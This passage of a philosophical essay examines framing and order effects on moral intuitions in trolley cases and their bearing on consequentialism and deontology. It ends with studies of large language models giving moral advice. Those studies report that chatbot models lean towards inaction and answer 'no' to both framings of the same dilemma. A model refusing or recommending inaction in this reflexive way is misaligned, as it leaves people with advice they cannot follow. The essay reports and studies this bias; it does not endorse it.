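| Rescue IV | Treating five wounded passengers instead of stopping the train before it hits a trapped man | Permissible | A missed gain |

In Rescue III the train is on automatic control, so the rescuer only has to refrain from stopping it. Quinn still counts this as doing harm, because the rescuer wants the train to go forward over the man in order to save the five. In Rescue IV the rescuer does not need the train to move.

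These two cases are difficult for Horowitz. In both, a man will die under a moving train unless the rescuer stops it, yet her explanation requires his death to seem a loss in one case and a missed gain in the other. The cases differ in whether the rescuer is using the train to reach the five, which is the feature Quinn cites. If that feature sets the reference point, her explanation relies on the distinction it was meant to replace. Horowitz could reply that Quinn's verdict on Rescue III is not widely shared. That would be a reasonable objection to Quinn, but it would leave her with less to explain.

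Loss aversion would also have to be very strong to make someone refuse to drive over one person to save five, since they must weigh one lost life more heavily than five gained ones. Experiments with money usually find that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. Lives may be different, but the disease problem doesn't show this. Prospect theory explains that problem by people's tendency to avoid gambles over gains and accept them over losses (Voorhoeve, 2009), and the rescue cases involve no gambles.

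### Replies to Horowitz

Frances Kamm replied in the same year with *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (Kamm 1998). She asks whether Kahneman and Tversky's methods and results are relevant to moral theory, and argues that the distinction between losses and missed gains doesn't always match the distinction between harming and not aiding. In an invented pair of cases, one person declines to send her own medicine to a dying stranger, and another intercepts medicine that somebody else has sent. If the reference point is the stranger's condition before the medicine arrives, the stranger misses a gain in both cases, so loss aversion can't explain why most people would condemn the interception more.

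This reply succeeds against the claim that the two distinctions are one. It doesn't show that loss aversion has no influence on the verdicts, or that the verdicts are true. Kahneman also doubts Kamm's method, which is to imagine a case, note her verdict, and then look for the factor that produced it. He told Voorhoeve that people typically have no access to the causes of their intuitions and make up a story instead. In an experiment by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants set compensation for a man shot during a robbery. The median award differed by $100,000 depending on whether he was in his regular shop or in one he was visiting because his regular shop was closed, yet people do not regard this as a good reason for higher compensation. Voorhoeve answered that philosophers such as Kamm also check whether the supposed reason determines their verdicts on other cases. This is a safeguard,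 although the person who proposed the reason usually does the checking.

van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, objects to another step in the argument. He argues that even if Horowitz's explanation were correct, she misconstrues the part that reflection plays in moral thinking. Someone who learns that she responds to the difference between losing and not gaining can ask whether that difference matters. She may decide that it does, because taking something from people is a different way of treating them from failing to give it to them. Or she may decide that it doesn't, as people do with the shop. In either case the psychological explanation does not settle the matter.

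van Roojen's objection defeats the inference from "psychology can explain this intuition" to "this intuition supports nothing". It doesn't restore the intuition's full weight, however. If loss aversion would make driving on seem wrong whether or not the doctrine is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and only the reflective judgment is left as evidence. That judgment may not be independent of the first one, and telling philosophers to reflect did not make their verdicts steadier in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment.

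Dreisbach objects that prospect theory, like the theory of rational choice it was meant to correct, focuses too much on consequences. She and Daniel Guevara later reinterpreted the disease problem. The blog post *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017) summarises their idea that "400 will die" may suggest a different causal mechanism from "200 will be saved". If readers imagine that the programme itself will kill people, their reluctance to choose it fits the doctrine of doing and allowing. But in the problem, the disease is expected to kill 600 people, and no programme is described as killing anyone.

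Cushman and Young (2011) offer an explanation that fits Quinn's cases better than loss aversion does. They propose that three distinctions (action and omission, means and side effect, contact and no contact) first affect people's non-moral judgments about what someone caused or intended, and that moral judgments follow from these. A deontologist could accept this, since most deontologists think that causing and intending harm matter morally. Kahneman also traces the aversion to pushing someone off a bridge to intuitions about causes, but he doesn't find those intuitions morally compelling. Deontologists and Kahneman can therefore agree about the psychology and still disagree about the doctrine, so Horowitz's argument gives little reason to lower one's credence in it.

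### Discounting the trolley verdicts

The order experiments are a better basis for an uneven discount, because they show which trolley verdicts change with the order of the cases. In the earlier example, Ann and Ben divided their credence among three views and then had the usual intuitions about Push and Switch. Each intuition had a probability of 0.9 if true and 0.2 if false. Suppose discounting a verdict changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

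| Treatment of the verdicts | Save the most lives | Double effect | Flat ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any verdict | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both trusted | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Only Switch discounted | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Only Push discounted | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Both discounted | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The third row is closest to what the experiments support, because judgments of Switch change with the order of the cases and judgments of Push barely do. Double effect loses support because it explains a contrast between the two cases, and that contrast is now weaker evidence. The view that one should save the most lives also loses a little, and the flat ban gains credence from both. The intuition about Switch was evidence against the ban, while the other two theories agreed with it. Thomson moved in the same direction when she later argued that the bystander should not flip the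 switch.

Consequentialism does better if its defenders can discount Push, but that alone can't put it ahead of double effect. If Ann ignored Push altogether, she would have the same credence in both theories, as Ben did after reading only Switch.

The verdict on Push is steadier, but there is still some reason to discount it. Its steadiness rules out noise but not a bias that people share, and physical contact is a plausible source of bias. Kahneman thinks that people who condemn pushing are following a rule against direct physical violence towards the innocent, which on reflection looks like a poor rule. Voorhoeve replied that people would probably still condemn the bystander for dropping the man through a trapdoor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that academics judged this version, Drop, less harshly than Push but still slightly bad, which partly supports both of them. A consequentialist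 can therefore explain away some of the condemnation of Push, but the rest counts against consequentialism.

Kahneman did not give up the verdict. He said he could not imagine blaming anyone for not pushing the man, but he could blame someone for not diverting the trolley. He also considers the intuition about diverting the trolley more sensible, because it has the form of a sensible rule. So the intuition he finds more defensible is the less stable one in the experiments, and anyone who discounts intuitions by stability alone will disagree with him about which to keep.

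### Why consequentialism does not win by default

Consequentialism also depends on intuitions. A consequentialist must judge that welfare is good, that five deaths are worse than one, and that we should add up the welfare of different people. They must also judge that nothing else matters in itself, including how far away the victims are and whether their deaths are a means or a side effect. This last judgment separates consequentialism from its rivals, most of which agree that outcomes matter. It is a very strong claim, because it is false if even one other thing matters in itself.

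The argument against the verdict on Push depends on an intuition. An experiment can show that physical contact makes people condemn an act, but it can't show that contact is morally irrelevant. People believe that contact is irrelevant because it seems so, and they may well be right. But if intuitions are unreliable in general, this one is too, which weakens both the verdict on Push and the argument against it.

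Kahneman similarly argues that people start from strong intuitions that contradict one another and build a moral system by keeping some and suppressing others. He told Voorhoeve that the appeal of consequentialism depends partly on keeping one's mind off the intuitions that conflict with it, and that Singer is very good at this. He found his own intuitions about abstract theories weaker than those about cases. He concluded that nobody can make all these intuitions coherent. His examples don't justify that much pessimism, since he also described people giving up mistaken intuitions after an explanation.

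Showing that two cases are alike does not favour consequentialism. Butterfill quotes Kumar and Campbell, who suggest that studies can show that whatever makes us respond differently to two similar cases does not justify the difference, and that we should then stop distinguishing between them. If we follow this advice for Push and Switch, we could judge both acts permissible or both wrong. Participants who treat the cases alike after reading Push usually do so by judging Switch more harshly. A consequentialist needs a separate reason to revise the verdict on Push instead, and that reason will probably be the intuition that it is better to save more lives.

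### Judgments about what counts for or against an act

Some deontologists never relied much on verdicts about whole cases. W. D. Ross held that it is self-evident that certain facts count for or against an act, such as that it would harm someone or keep a promise. What a person ought to do depends on how these considerations weigh against each other, which Ross thought we can never know. Philip Stratton-Lake predicted that framing would not change judgments about which facts count, because it is hard to imagine someone thinking that the death of an innocent person doesn't count against an act.

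Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, tested this prediction in six online experiments, each with 98 to 320 people in the UK. In the trolley experiments, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 6 with one or both of two statements: that the death of the bystander counts against acting, and that saving the five counts in favour of it. Ratings of 4 or higher counted as agreement.

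The first two experiments changed the agent from "Abigail" to "you" and found no effect. But about a quarter of the participants in the first did not agree that the death counts against acting. In the second, where everyone judged both Switch and Push, 17% agreed that the death counts against acting in only one of the two cases, and 20% did the same with the five lives.

The third experiment used the disease problem. The certain programme was chosen by 66% of participants under the "saved" wording and 20% under the "die" wording. The wording had less effect on judgments of relevance. Under the "die" wording, 92% agreed that the 400 deaths count against the certain programme, and under the "saved" wording, 74% agreed that the 400 people not being saved count against it. Dreisbach and Guevara's idea that readers imagine a lethal programme doesn't easily explain this gap, because the "die" version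 of the statement specified that people would die from the disease. Agreement with the other three statements did not differ reliably between wordings.

Andow's last three experiments tested order. The clearest shift was in the judgment that saving five lives counts in favour of acting in Switch. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) suspected that many participants had taken "counts in favour" to mean "should be done". He reran two of Andow's experiments, with 427 and 399 people. Half of his participants saw Andow's wording. The other half first answered whether the agent should act, then read a longer statement that called the five lives "a positive aspect" of the act and asked people to evaluate it on its own. They could only agree or disagree.

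| Experiment | People per order | Agree, Switch first | Agree, Switch after Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andow, "counts in favour" | About 105 | 82% | 69% |
| Andow, same statement after a question about permissibility | 49 and 36 | 90% | 78% |
| Andow, "at least one moral reason in favour" | About 100 | 93% | 75% |
| Dabbagh, Andow's first wording | About 100 | 91% | 62% |
| Dabbagh, new wording | About 100 | 95% | 93% |

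Andow concludes that framing effects on these judgments are minor and that critics now have the burden of proof, though he says his results can't support a strident defence of intuitionism. His conclusion is slightly generous to intuitionists. The wording he considers least ambiguous gave a shift of 18 points, close to the average of 20 that Demaree-Cotton found for other moral judgments. The shift in his second experiment on order effects was not statistically significant, but that experiment had fewer people in each group.

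Dabbagh's rewording removed the order effect and raised overall agreement with the two statements from 70% to 90% in his first experiment and from 66% to 87% in his second. Only about 90% of participants correctly answered a simple question about which of three people is shortest, so agreement was as high as one could expect when some people misread or click carelessly. The share who gave different answers for Push and Switch fell from 23% to 10% in the first experiment and from 26% to 12% in the second.

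But the new wording may have made agreement too easy. The statement begins by describing the death as a negative aspect of the act, and participants then say whether they agree that it counts against acting. Dabbagh accepts that people might be agreeing only with the first part, though he thinks this unlikely. He changed several things at once, so the results don't show which change mattered. The yes-or-no format also hides changes in strength, which matter on Ross's view because the considerations have to be weighed. Dabbagh concludes only that the experiments fail to show that moral intuitions are unreliable, not that the intuitions are reliable.

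Neither set of experiments helps to choose between consequentialism and deontology. Consequentialists and deontologists both think that a death counts against an act and that five saved lives count in its favour. They disagree about whether anything else counts, such as using the person as a means, and neither Andow nor Dabbagh asked about that.

### What each side can claim

A sceptic can say that verdicts on Switch and Loop are poor evidence, and that nobody should hold a theory confidently because it fits them. The same experiments don't justify extending this doubt to every moral judgment, since under at least one wording participants agreed almost unanimously that a death counts against an act.

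Consequentialists can say that the contrast between Push and Switch supports the doctrine of double effect less than it seemed to, and that people condemn Push partly because it involves physical contact. How much their credence in consequentialism should rise depends mostly on their prior credence, which they also have to discount.

Deontologists can still object to consequentialism, because most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, whichever order they read the cases in. But deontologists have less reason to be confident about which of their principles explains the objection. The experiments weaken the case for double effect over a flat ban on killing, but Horowitz's argument does little to weaken the doctrine of doing and allowing.

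Mixed views hold that both outcomes and other considerations count, so that, for example, it is wrong to kill one person to save five but perhaps not to save a million. Judgments about what is morally relevant support the claim that outcomes count, and the verdict on Push suggests that something else does too. But a mixed view also needs weights for these considerations, and people get them mainly from verdicts on hard cases, where order and wording have the most influence. Someone who favours a mixed view should therefore be more confident that several things matter than about how much each matters, and should spread her credence over a range of weights.

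## Selecting and combining steadier intuitions

A philosopher who needs steadier verdicts on hard cases, for instance to set the weights in a mixed view, can keep only the verdicts she is sure of, judge each case under several frames, pool her verdicts with other people's, or adjust her verdicts and principles until they fit together.

### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Two studies in Jennifer Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) found that verdicts on concrete cases are often stable and that people have some awareness of this stability. These findings challenge the sceptical claim that people can't tell which of their intuitions will waver, so a philosopher could use her own confidence to decide which verdicts to trust.

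The studies give this only limited support. Participants in the second one judged whether acts were right or wrong, and *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists 30 people in each order. If opinion on a case is evenly divided, a sample of that size would detect a 20-point order effect (the average in Demaree-Cotton's table) only about a third of the time. So some of the cases that looked stable may have shifted moderately.

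Wright's finding is compatible with the 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in which philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as the rest. People may feel surer about the steadier cases even if those who call their opinions stable are no steadier than other people.

Confidence may also indicate agreement more than truth. In the psychologist Asher Koriat's model, the stronger an intuition feels to someone, the more likely other people are to share it. An intuition can be strong and widely shared but false, as the acceptance of slavery in Aristotle's Athens shows.

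Framing can also affect a rule that keeps only strong verdicts because, as Andow points out, an intuition may be fairly firm under one frame and noncommittal under another. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, the average rating of Switch was 0.58 points above the midpoint of the scale when the case came first and 0.82 points below when it came last. A rule that kept every rating at least half a point from the midpoint would accept both of these opposite verdicts.

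Shafer-Landau's verdict on torturing a child, which he defended against Sinnott-Armstrong in 2008, is much firmer. Sinnott-Armstrong replied, as quoted in Butterfill's lecture slides *Framing Effects*, that the general error rate for moral intuitions applies to each one unless there is a special reason to put it in a safer class. He also thinks that someone who needs such a reason is relying on an inference, so the intuition is not justified by itself.

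Demaree-Cotton replies that this confuses the belief that torture is wrong with the belief that one's intuition about torture is justified. Someone may have to infer the second belief from the evidence on framing, but they don't infer the first from it, and probably couldn't. The evidence only removes a reason for doubt. The dispute makes little difference to someone who works with credences, since the verdict on torture is strong and almost unanimous, and so clearly belongs in a safer class.

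However, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 between theories that agree about torture, even if its error rate is one in a million. A philosopher could change the case so that the theories disagree, for example by supposing that torturing the child would save a million people, but most people would then be less sure of their answer.

Some firm verdicts do separate the theories. In Transplant, simple consequentialism implies that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that only 8% of verdicts on that case reversed within a week. If a verdict like this has an error rate of 0.05, its likelihood ratio is 19, while three independent verdicts, each with an error rate of 0.30, have a combined ratio of only about 13. Consequentialists can still argue that people's reaction to Transplant reflects a shared bias, which stability would not rule out.

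Ignoring the weaker verdicts can also favour one theory over another. The flat ban on killing gained credence when Ann discounted her verdict on Switch, and it would gain more if she ignored the verdict. Giving the verdict a higher error rate would be better than ignoring it.

### Judging a case under several frames

If a verdict depends on the frame, judging the case under several frames and averaging the results is a remedy only if the frames' influences cancel out. Suppose Clara rates Switch under three frames on a scale from 1 to 6, where anything above 3.5 favours flipping the switch. The last two columns give two possible explanations of her ratings, each assuming a different rating that she would give if no frame influenced her.

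| How Clara reads Switch | Her rating | Frame's influence if her unframed rating is 3.4 | Frame's influence if it is 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Push | 2.4 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| In the "kill" wording | 3.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| In the "save" wording | 4.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| Average | 3.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the first explanation is right, the influences cancel out and the average is correct. If the second is right, the average is half a point too low and puts Clara on the wrong side of the midpoint. Her ratings are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to determine which explanation is right. If she leaves out the rating after Push, the average of the other two is 3.9, and her verdict changes.

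The same problem arises with real data from Wiegmann and colleagues' experiments, where ratings of Switch averaged 4.45 when people judged it alone, 4.08 when it came first in a sequence and 2.68 when it came last. The average of the last two figures is 3.38, slightly against diverting the train, while the average of all three is 3.74, slightly in favour. But judging Switch alone is almost the same as judging it first, so the average of all three counts nearly the same frame twice.

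Pairing the "kill" wording with the "save" wording is a reasonable way to balance them, although they may not be equally strong. Push is harder to balance because no known case raises the rating of Switch as much as Push lowers it. The nearest candidate, PosPush, raised it by only about 0.4 points, and that result was weak. Judging Switch alone is not a neutral baseline either, since separate and joint evaluation can produce opposite rankings of the same acts.

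A stricter rule is to keep a verdict only if it is the same under every frame. Such a verdict is better evidence than one given under an unknown frame, like Clara's condemnation of Switch. But the rule leaves her with fewer verdicts, and it doesn't remove mistakes she makes under every frame.

Clara also has to distinguish the influence of a frame from ordinary wavering. If she gives different verdicts on Switch in two orders, she may have changed her mind for some unrelated reason. She would need to judge the case several times in each order, preferably far enough apart that she doesn't just repeat a remembered answer.

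Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that repeated judging makes people more extreme. Among the ratings that changed without leaving their side of the midpoint, 45% became more extreme, which is close to what chance would produce. A more serious drawback is that repetition takes time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of bioethicists deciding which of several COVID-19 patients should receive the only ventilator. Doctors can't wait a week to see whether their verdict lasts, but the people who write a hospital's ventilator policy can.

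Another option is to average over different cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that influences on single dilemmas may largely cancel out over a series, which could be why a person's overall pattern of answers is fairly stable. Averaging would help a psychologist who wants to know how willing someone is to sacrifice one person for several. It is less useful for testing the doctrine of double effect, because it would remove the difference between Push and Switch that the doctrine depends on.

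### Pooling many judges

Other people's verdicts can correct errors that Clara would repeat however often she judged a case. If each person is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of a group of 11 would be wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 almost never. But shared errors, such as those from reading the cases in the same order, don't cancel out.

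A researcher can control for order effects by giving each order to half the participants, but the pooled result may be uninformative. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, the majority for diverting the train in one order was exactly as large as the majority against it in the other, so pooling the two groups gives an even split.

Selecting only the steadiest judges would probably not improve the pool much. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, reversals were spread across people almost as they would be by chance, so most of the people who looked steady were probably just lucky.

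Jennifer Zamzow and Shaun Nichols took a more positive view of variation in *Variations in Ethical Intuitions* (2009). According to a 2013 blog post about the paper, *Ethical Intuitions and the Data/Phenomena Distinction*, they discuss an analogy in which intuitions are to ethical theories what experimental results are to scientific theories. Scientists don't abandon a theory because their measurements vary.

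The distinction in the post's title comes from the philosophers of science James Bogen and James Woodward. Thermometer readings taken as lead melts are data, and they vary. The melting point of lead is a phenomenon, which scientists infer from many readings. A theory has to explain the melting point but not every reading.

On this approach, a moral theory would have to fit patterns that persist across people and frames, rather than each person's rating of Switch. One such pattern is that people rate Switch better than Push. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, this difference appeared in both orders, but its size depended heavily on the order. The direction of the difference is therefore better evidence than its size.

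The analogy is weak in one respect, though, because the melting point of lead helps cause the thermometer readings, whereas it is disputed whether the wrongness of pushing helps cause people's verdicts on it. Combining thousands of verdicts can produce a very precise estimate of what people think, but a utilitarian can accept that estimate and still argue that people are wrong.

Zamzow and Nichols also argue that variation in intuitions can be useful, much as a science can benefit when researchers pursue different hypotheses. People who start from different intuitions are likely to develop different theories, so a varied field is less likely to overlook a good one. Andow warns that an influential paper might frame a case in a way that makes one position seem more intuitive than it otherwise would, and that everyone in the debate could then spend years on that position. A field whose members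 first met the case in different ways would be less vulnerable to this. Variation is therefore a reason to expect better theories, but it doesn't justify giving more weight to the intuitions that inspired them.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare a person who changes her verdict for no reason to two equally competent people who disagree. Many philosophers think that people in such a disagreement should trust their own verdicts less, and the same reasoning applies to someone who disagrees with her past self. Combining one person's verdicts over time is therefore similar to combining the verdicts of many people. Using many people should remove more error, because a person shares her upbringing and education with her past self but not with everyone else.

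### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium rather than calculating averages. They work back and forth between verdicts on cases, the principles that might explain them, and any theoretical considerations that bear on either. When these conflict, they revise whichever seems least defensible, and they continue until everything fits together acceptably well. Any type of belief can be revised, so principles and verdicts can each overturn the other.

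Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that nobody can reach this state while making incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances. So Clara has to settle on one verdict for each case, and the order in which she reads the cases may determine which. Suppose she is half a point stricter than the average participant in O'Hara and colleagues' experiment, where ratings above 5 mean disapproval.

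| | Clara reads Switch, then Loop, then Push | Clara reads Push, then Loop, then Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.6 (acceptable) | 4.6 (acceptable) |
| Loop | 3.5 (acceptable) | 5.3 (wrong) |
| Push | 5.6 (wrong) | 6.0 (wrong) |
| A principle that fits | People may redirect an existing threat but not start a new one | Double effect |

Each principle fits the verdicts Clara derived it from. In both cases she has reached an equilibrium, with no conflict left to make her reconsider. She therefore can't use coherence to decide which equilibrium is better.

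Order can also influence conclusions through the principles a person adopts. When two beliefs conflict, philosophers often give up the weaker one. Andow quotes a paper in which Sommers asks which of two beliefs is stronger and which is psychologically harder to give up. Suppose Clara adopts the principle about redirecting threats and later finds Loop mildly wrong. She will probably keep the principle and drop the verdict. If she had adopted double effect first, the same mild reaction would have seemed to confirm it. The cases she read early can therefore shape her conclusions long after their direct effect has worn off.

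Clara can avoid this second problem by writing down every verdict and its strength before she adopts any principle, then comparing all the candidate principles with the whole list. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which the order of the evidence makes no difference. But it doesn't solve the first problem, because her verdicts still depend on the order in which she read the cases.

It is unclear how often the order of cases decides which principle philosophers adopt in practice. Order affected philosophers' endorsement of double effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study but not in their 2015 study. Those questionnaires also took minutes, while philosophers usually work towards an equilibrium over years.

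Defenders of the method can reply that it already allows for framing effects. The theoretical considerations in reflective equilibrium can include psychology, so once Clara learns that ratings of Loop depend on which case comes before it, she has a reason to give Loop less weight. Van Roojen gave Horowitz a similar answer. This is a good defence in principle, but it requires Clara to know which of her verdicts are affected, and asking philosophers to reflect did not make their verdicts steadier in the 2015 experiment. She would have to rely on published experiments or test herself.

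A second defence is that people sometimes revise their beliefs for good reasons. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which people sometimes changed a moral belief after hearing a strong counterargument, or changed a verdict when they realised that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. Reflection can therefore correct some mistakes, although it did not seem to cause most of the reversals in their own study. But a person who notices a conflict between a verdict and a principle may give up the wrong one.

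Defenders can also correctly point out that every method has to start somewhere, and that a Bayesian's result depends on her prior. But a Bayesian's conclusion shows how much uncertainty remains, whereas a philosopher who reaches one equilibrium may not notice that she could have reached another.

Clara can find out by starting again with the cases in a different order, ideally after a long break, or by comparing her conclusions with those of someone who learned the cases differently. In both equilibria from the example above, pushing the hiker is wrong and flipping the switch is permissible. The equilibria differ on Loop and on which principle explains the other verdicts. Clara can therefore be fairly confident about Push and Switch, and should divide her credence between the two principles.

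## Weighting moral theories for AI systems

Clara has to settle only her own credences, but people who build an AI system that gives moral advice or helps a hospital allocate organs have to settle weights that will affect many others. Unstable judgments can get into the system in two ways. The designers can survey people and fit the weights to their answers, which carries the instability of those answers into the weights. Or they can rely on the verdicts of a large language model, whose instability need not resemble that of people.

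### Weights fitted to people's answers

Researchers call the survey method moral preference elicitation. Boerstler and colleagues followed the usual procedure in the kidney experiments they report in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and in the second experiment it had three steps.

1. The researchers picked features of patients that might matter: years of life gained from a transplant, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, working hours afterwards, and obesity.
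2. They invented pairs of patients who differed in these features and asked participants which patient should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions.
3. They fitted a weight to each feature, so that the weights predicted each participant's choices as well as possible.

The formula they used for the third step, the Bradley–Terry model, is

log odds of choosing A over B = sum over all features of weight × (A's value − B's value).

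A system can then give the kidney to the patient with the higher weighted total. Suppose someone's answers yield a weight of 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.40 for each dependant. Patient A would gain 10 years and has one dependant, while patient B would gain 20 years and has none. The log odds of choosing A are −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6, or a 35% chance of choosing A, so the kidney goes to B. If a week later the same person's answers yield weights of 0.05 and 0.60, the log odds are +0.1 and the kidney goes to A. Designers could fit credences in moral theories in much the same way, by asking about cases on which the theories disagree.

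Most designers run such a survey once. Boerstler and colleagues ran theirs up to ten times in two weeks and repeated six of the pairs in every session, three meant to be easy and three meant to be hard. In the second experiment, the 52 people who answered enough questions gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

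These figures understate how often two answers conflict, because they count departures from a person's most common answer. Two random answers from the same person on a hard pair would differ about 17% to 20% of the time, judging by the average and the spread. That is a little above the 14% of trolley-style verdicts that reversed within a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. But Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the position of the patients and the order of the features between repeats, so their figure includes order effects as well as ordinary wavering.

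They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models from sessions with different people would presumably agree less, since even models fitted to all of each person's answers agreed on only 73% to 75%. For a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule, models from two sessions agreed on only about 88% of pairs. So roughly 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between one person's sessions come from fitting a model to a few dozen answers, and about 8 from changes in the person.

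Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when their own weights gave the two patients similar totals. This is a problem for designers because close cases reveal the most about someone's weights. Some people may be indifferent between two patients, in which case switching isn't a mistake. But the choice still matters to the patients, and a designer who fits weights to such answers will mistake random choices for preferences.

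Pooling answers from many participants smooths out individual wavering, but designers could mistake the resulting percentage for a credence. On one hard pair, 53% of all answers favoured giving the kidney to the first patient. The figure would be the same if 53% of people were certain of that choice and 47% were certain of the other, or if everyone were guessing. People gave their usual answer to this pair 86% of the time, so most of the split is disagreement between people, which shows little about how uncertain anybody ought to be.

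Boerstler and colleagues think one survey session is enough where people have clear preferences, or where 80% to 90% stability will do, but not for a matter like organ allocation. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or patients might give more stable answers.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

Instead of surveying people, a designer can use a language model's own verdicts, much as millions of people do when they ask a chatbot for advice. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the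 models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording a question could change their advice. Wording influenced people too, but much less. A second study with 474 people and a third using everyday stories from Reddit showed the same pattern.

404 Media illustrated the bias with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model of this kind answers no when asked "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and also answers no when asked whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. Nobody can follow both answers, whichever moral theory is true.

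The lean towards inaction is less clearly an error. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 218 pairs of scenarios. In the first version of one pair, a friend will kill a badly injured deer only if the agent tells him to. In the second, he will kill it unless the agent stops him. A model that chooses not to intervene in either version lets the deer live in the first and die in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as bias. But someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing, or who thinks she should not interfere with her friend, could consistently make the same choices.

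Lee and colleagues tested eight models. The share of pairs in which a model favoured the same outcome both times was lowest for Gemma 3 12B (44%) and highest for Llama 3.1 70B (84%), with GPT-4o-mini at 53% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 71%. In all three families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more consistent. The 218 pairs were deliberately difficult. On average, the models answered no to both versions in 30% of them, compared with 17% of a random sample of all the scenarios. A model that rarely answers no to both versions can still be inconsistent, as Gemini did so in 6% of the pairs but answered yes to both in 23%. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the double refusals, sometimes by making the models more likely to choose to act in both versions.

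A model that answers "no" too often may be responding to the word, to its place in the list of options, or to the kind of verdict it expresses. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these influences by asking the same questions with "approve" and "oppose", with the options in both orders, and with neutral labels such as A and B. He tested ten newer models in 23 configurations on 20 dilemmas, for about 1.35 million trials in all. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

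Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed the largest bias on the ordinary test. It endorsed the option with the better balance of costs and benefits 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes". Huang traced 70 of these points to the word and 21 to its position, and found no clear bias towards rejection itself. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed a bias of only 8 points on the same test. With neutral labels, though, it had a 42-point bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. A designer who only swapped the wording of yes-or-no questions would have wrongly judged GPT-5.6-Luna to be the steadier model.

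All 23 configurations showed at least one bias of this sort. Huang also had the models rate each option on a numerical scale and, separately, state their decisions in free text, which a second model classified. Both methods gave much steadier results. So some of the instability comes from the yes-or-no format, and changing the format removes it.

Cheung and colleagues found a likely source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the untuned version and one that researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Maier told Dolan that the company's efforts to produce what people consider good chatbot behaviour had induced the biases. If he is right, developers can change at least some of them.

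### The same story told differently

People who want advice usually describe a situation in their own words, so the way they tell it may matter more than the form of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each post in several ways. Some versions changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, some retold the story from a different point of view, and some added a persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Four other models then blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict.

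In a smaller test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed only the instructions. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a separate message that sets up the conversation, or removed them and let the model reply freely. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the model's usual one.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
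| Trivial edit | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Persuasive remark | 12% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Different point of view | 17% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Explanation first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Instructions moved | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the trivial edits as noise, because the models contradicted themselves on 8.3% of the unaltered posts anyway. That baseline is too generous, since it counts a post if any one of three runs differed. A single new run would depart from the usual verdict perhaps 3% to 5% of the time, so trivial edits probably changed a few verdicts too. The effect of the point of view is far above either baseline.

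A model may reasonably change its verdict in response to a persuasive remark, because the remark can contain real information. For example, an admission that "this isn't the first time" is evidence about the narrator. The models tended to blame narrators slightly more often when the narrators defended themselves. Changes in verdict caused by the point of view are harder to justify. Retelling a story in the third person removes the forum's jargon and the narrator's voice, but two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the original central conflict.

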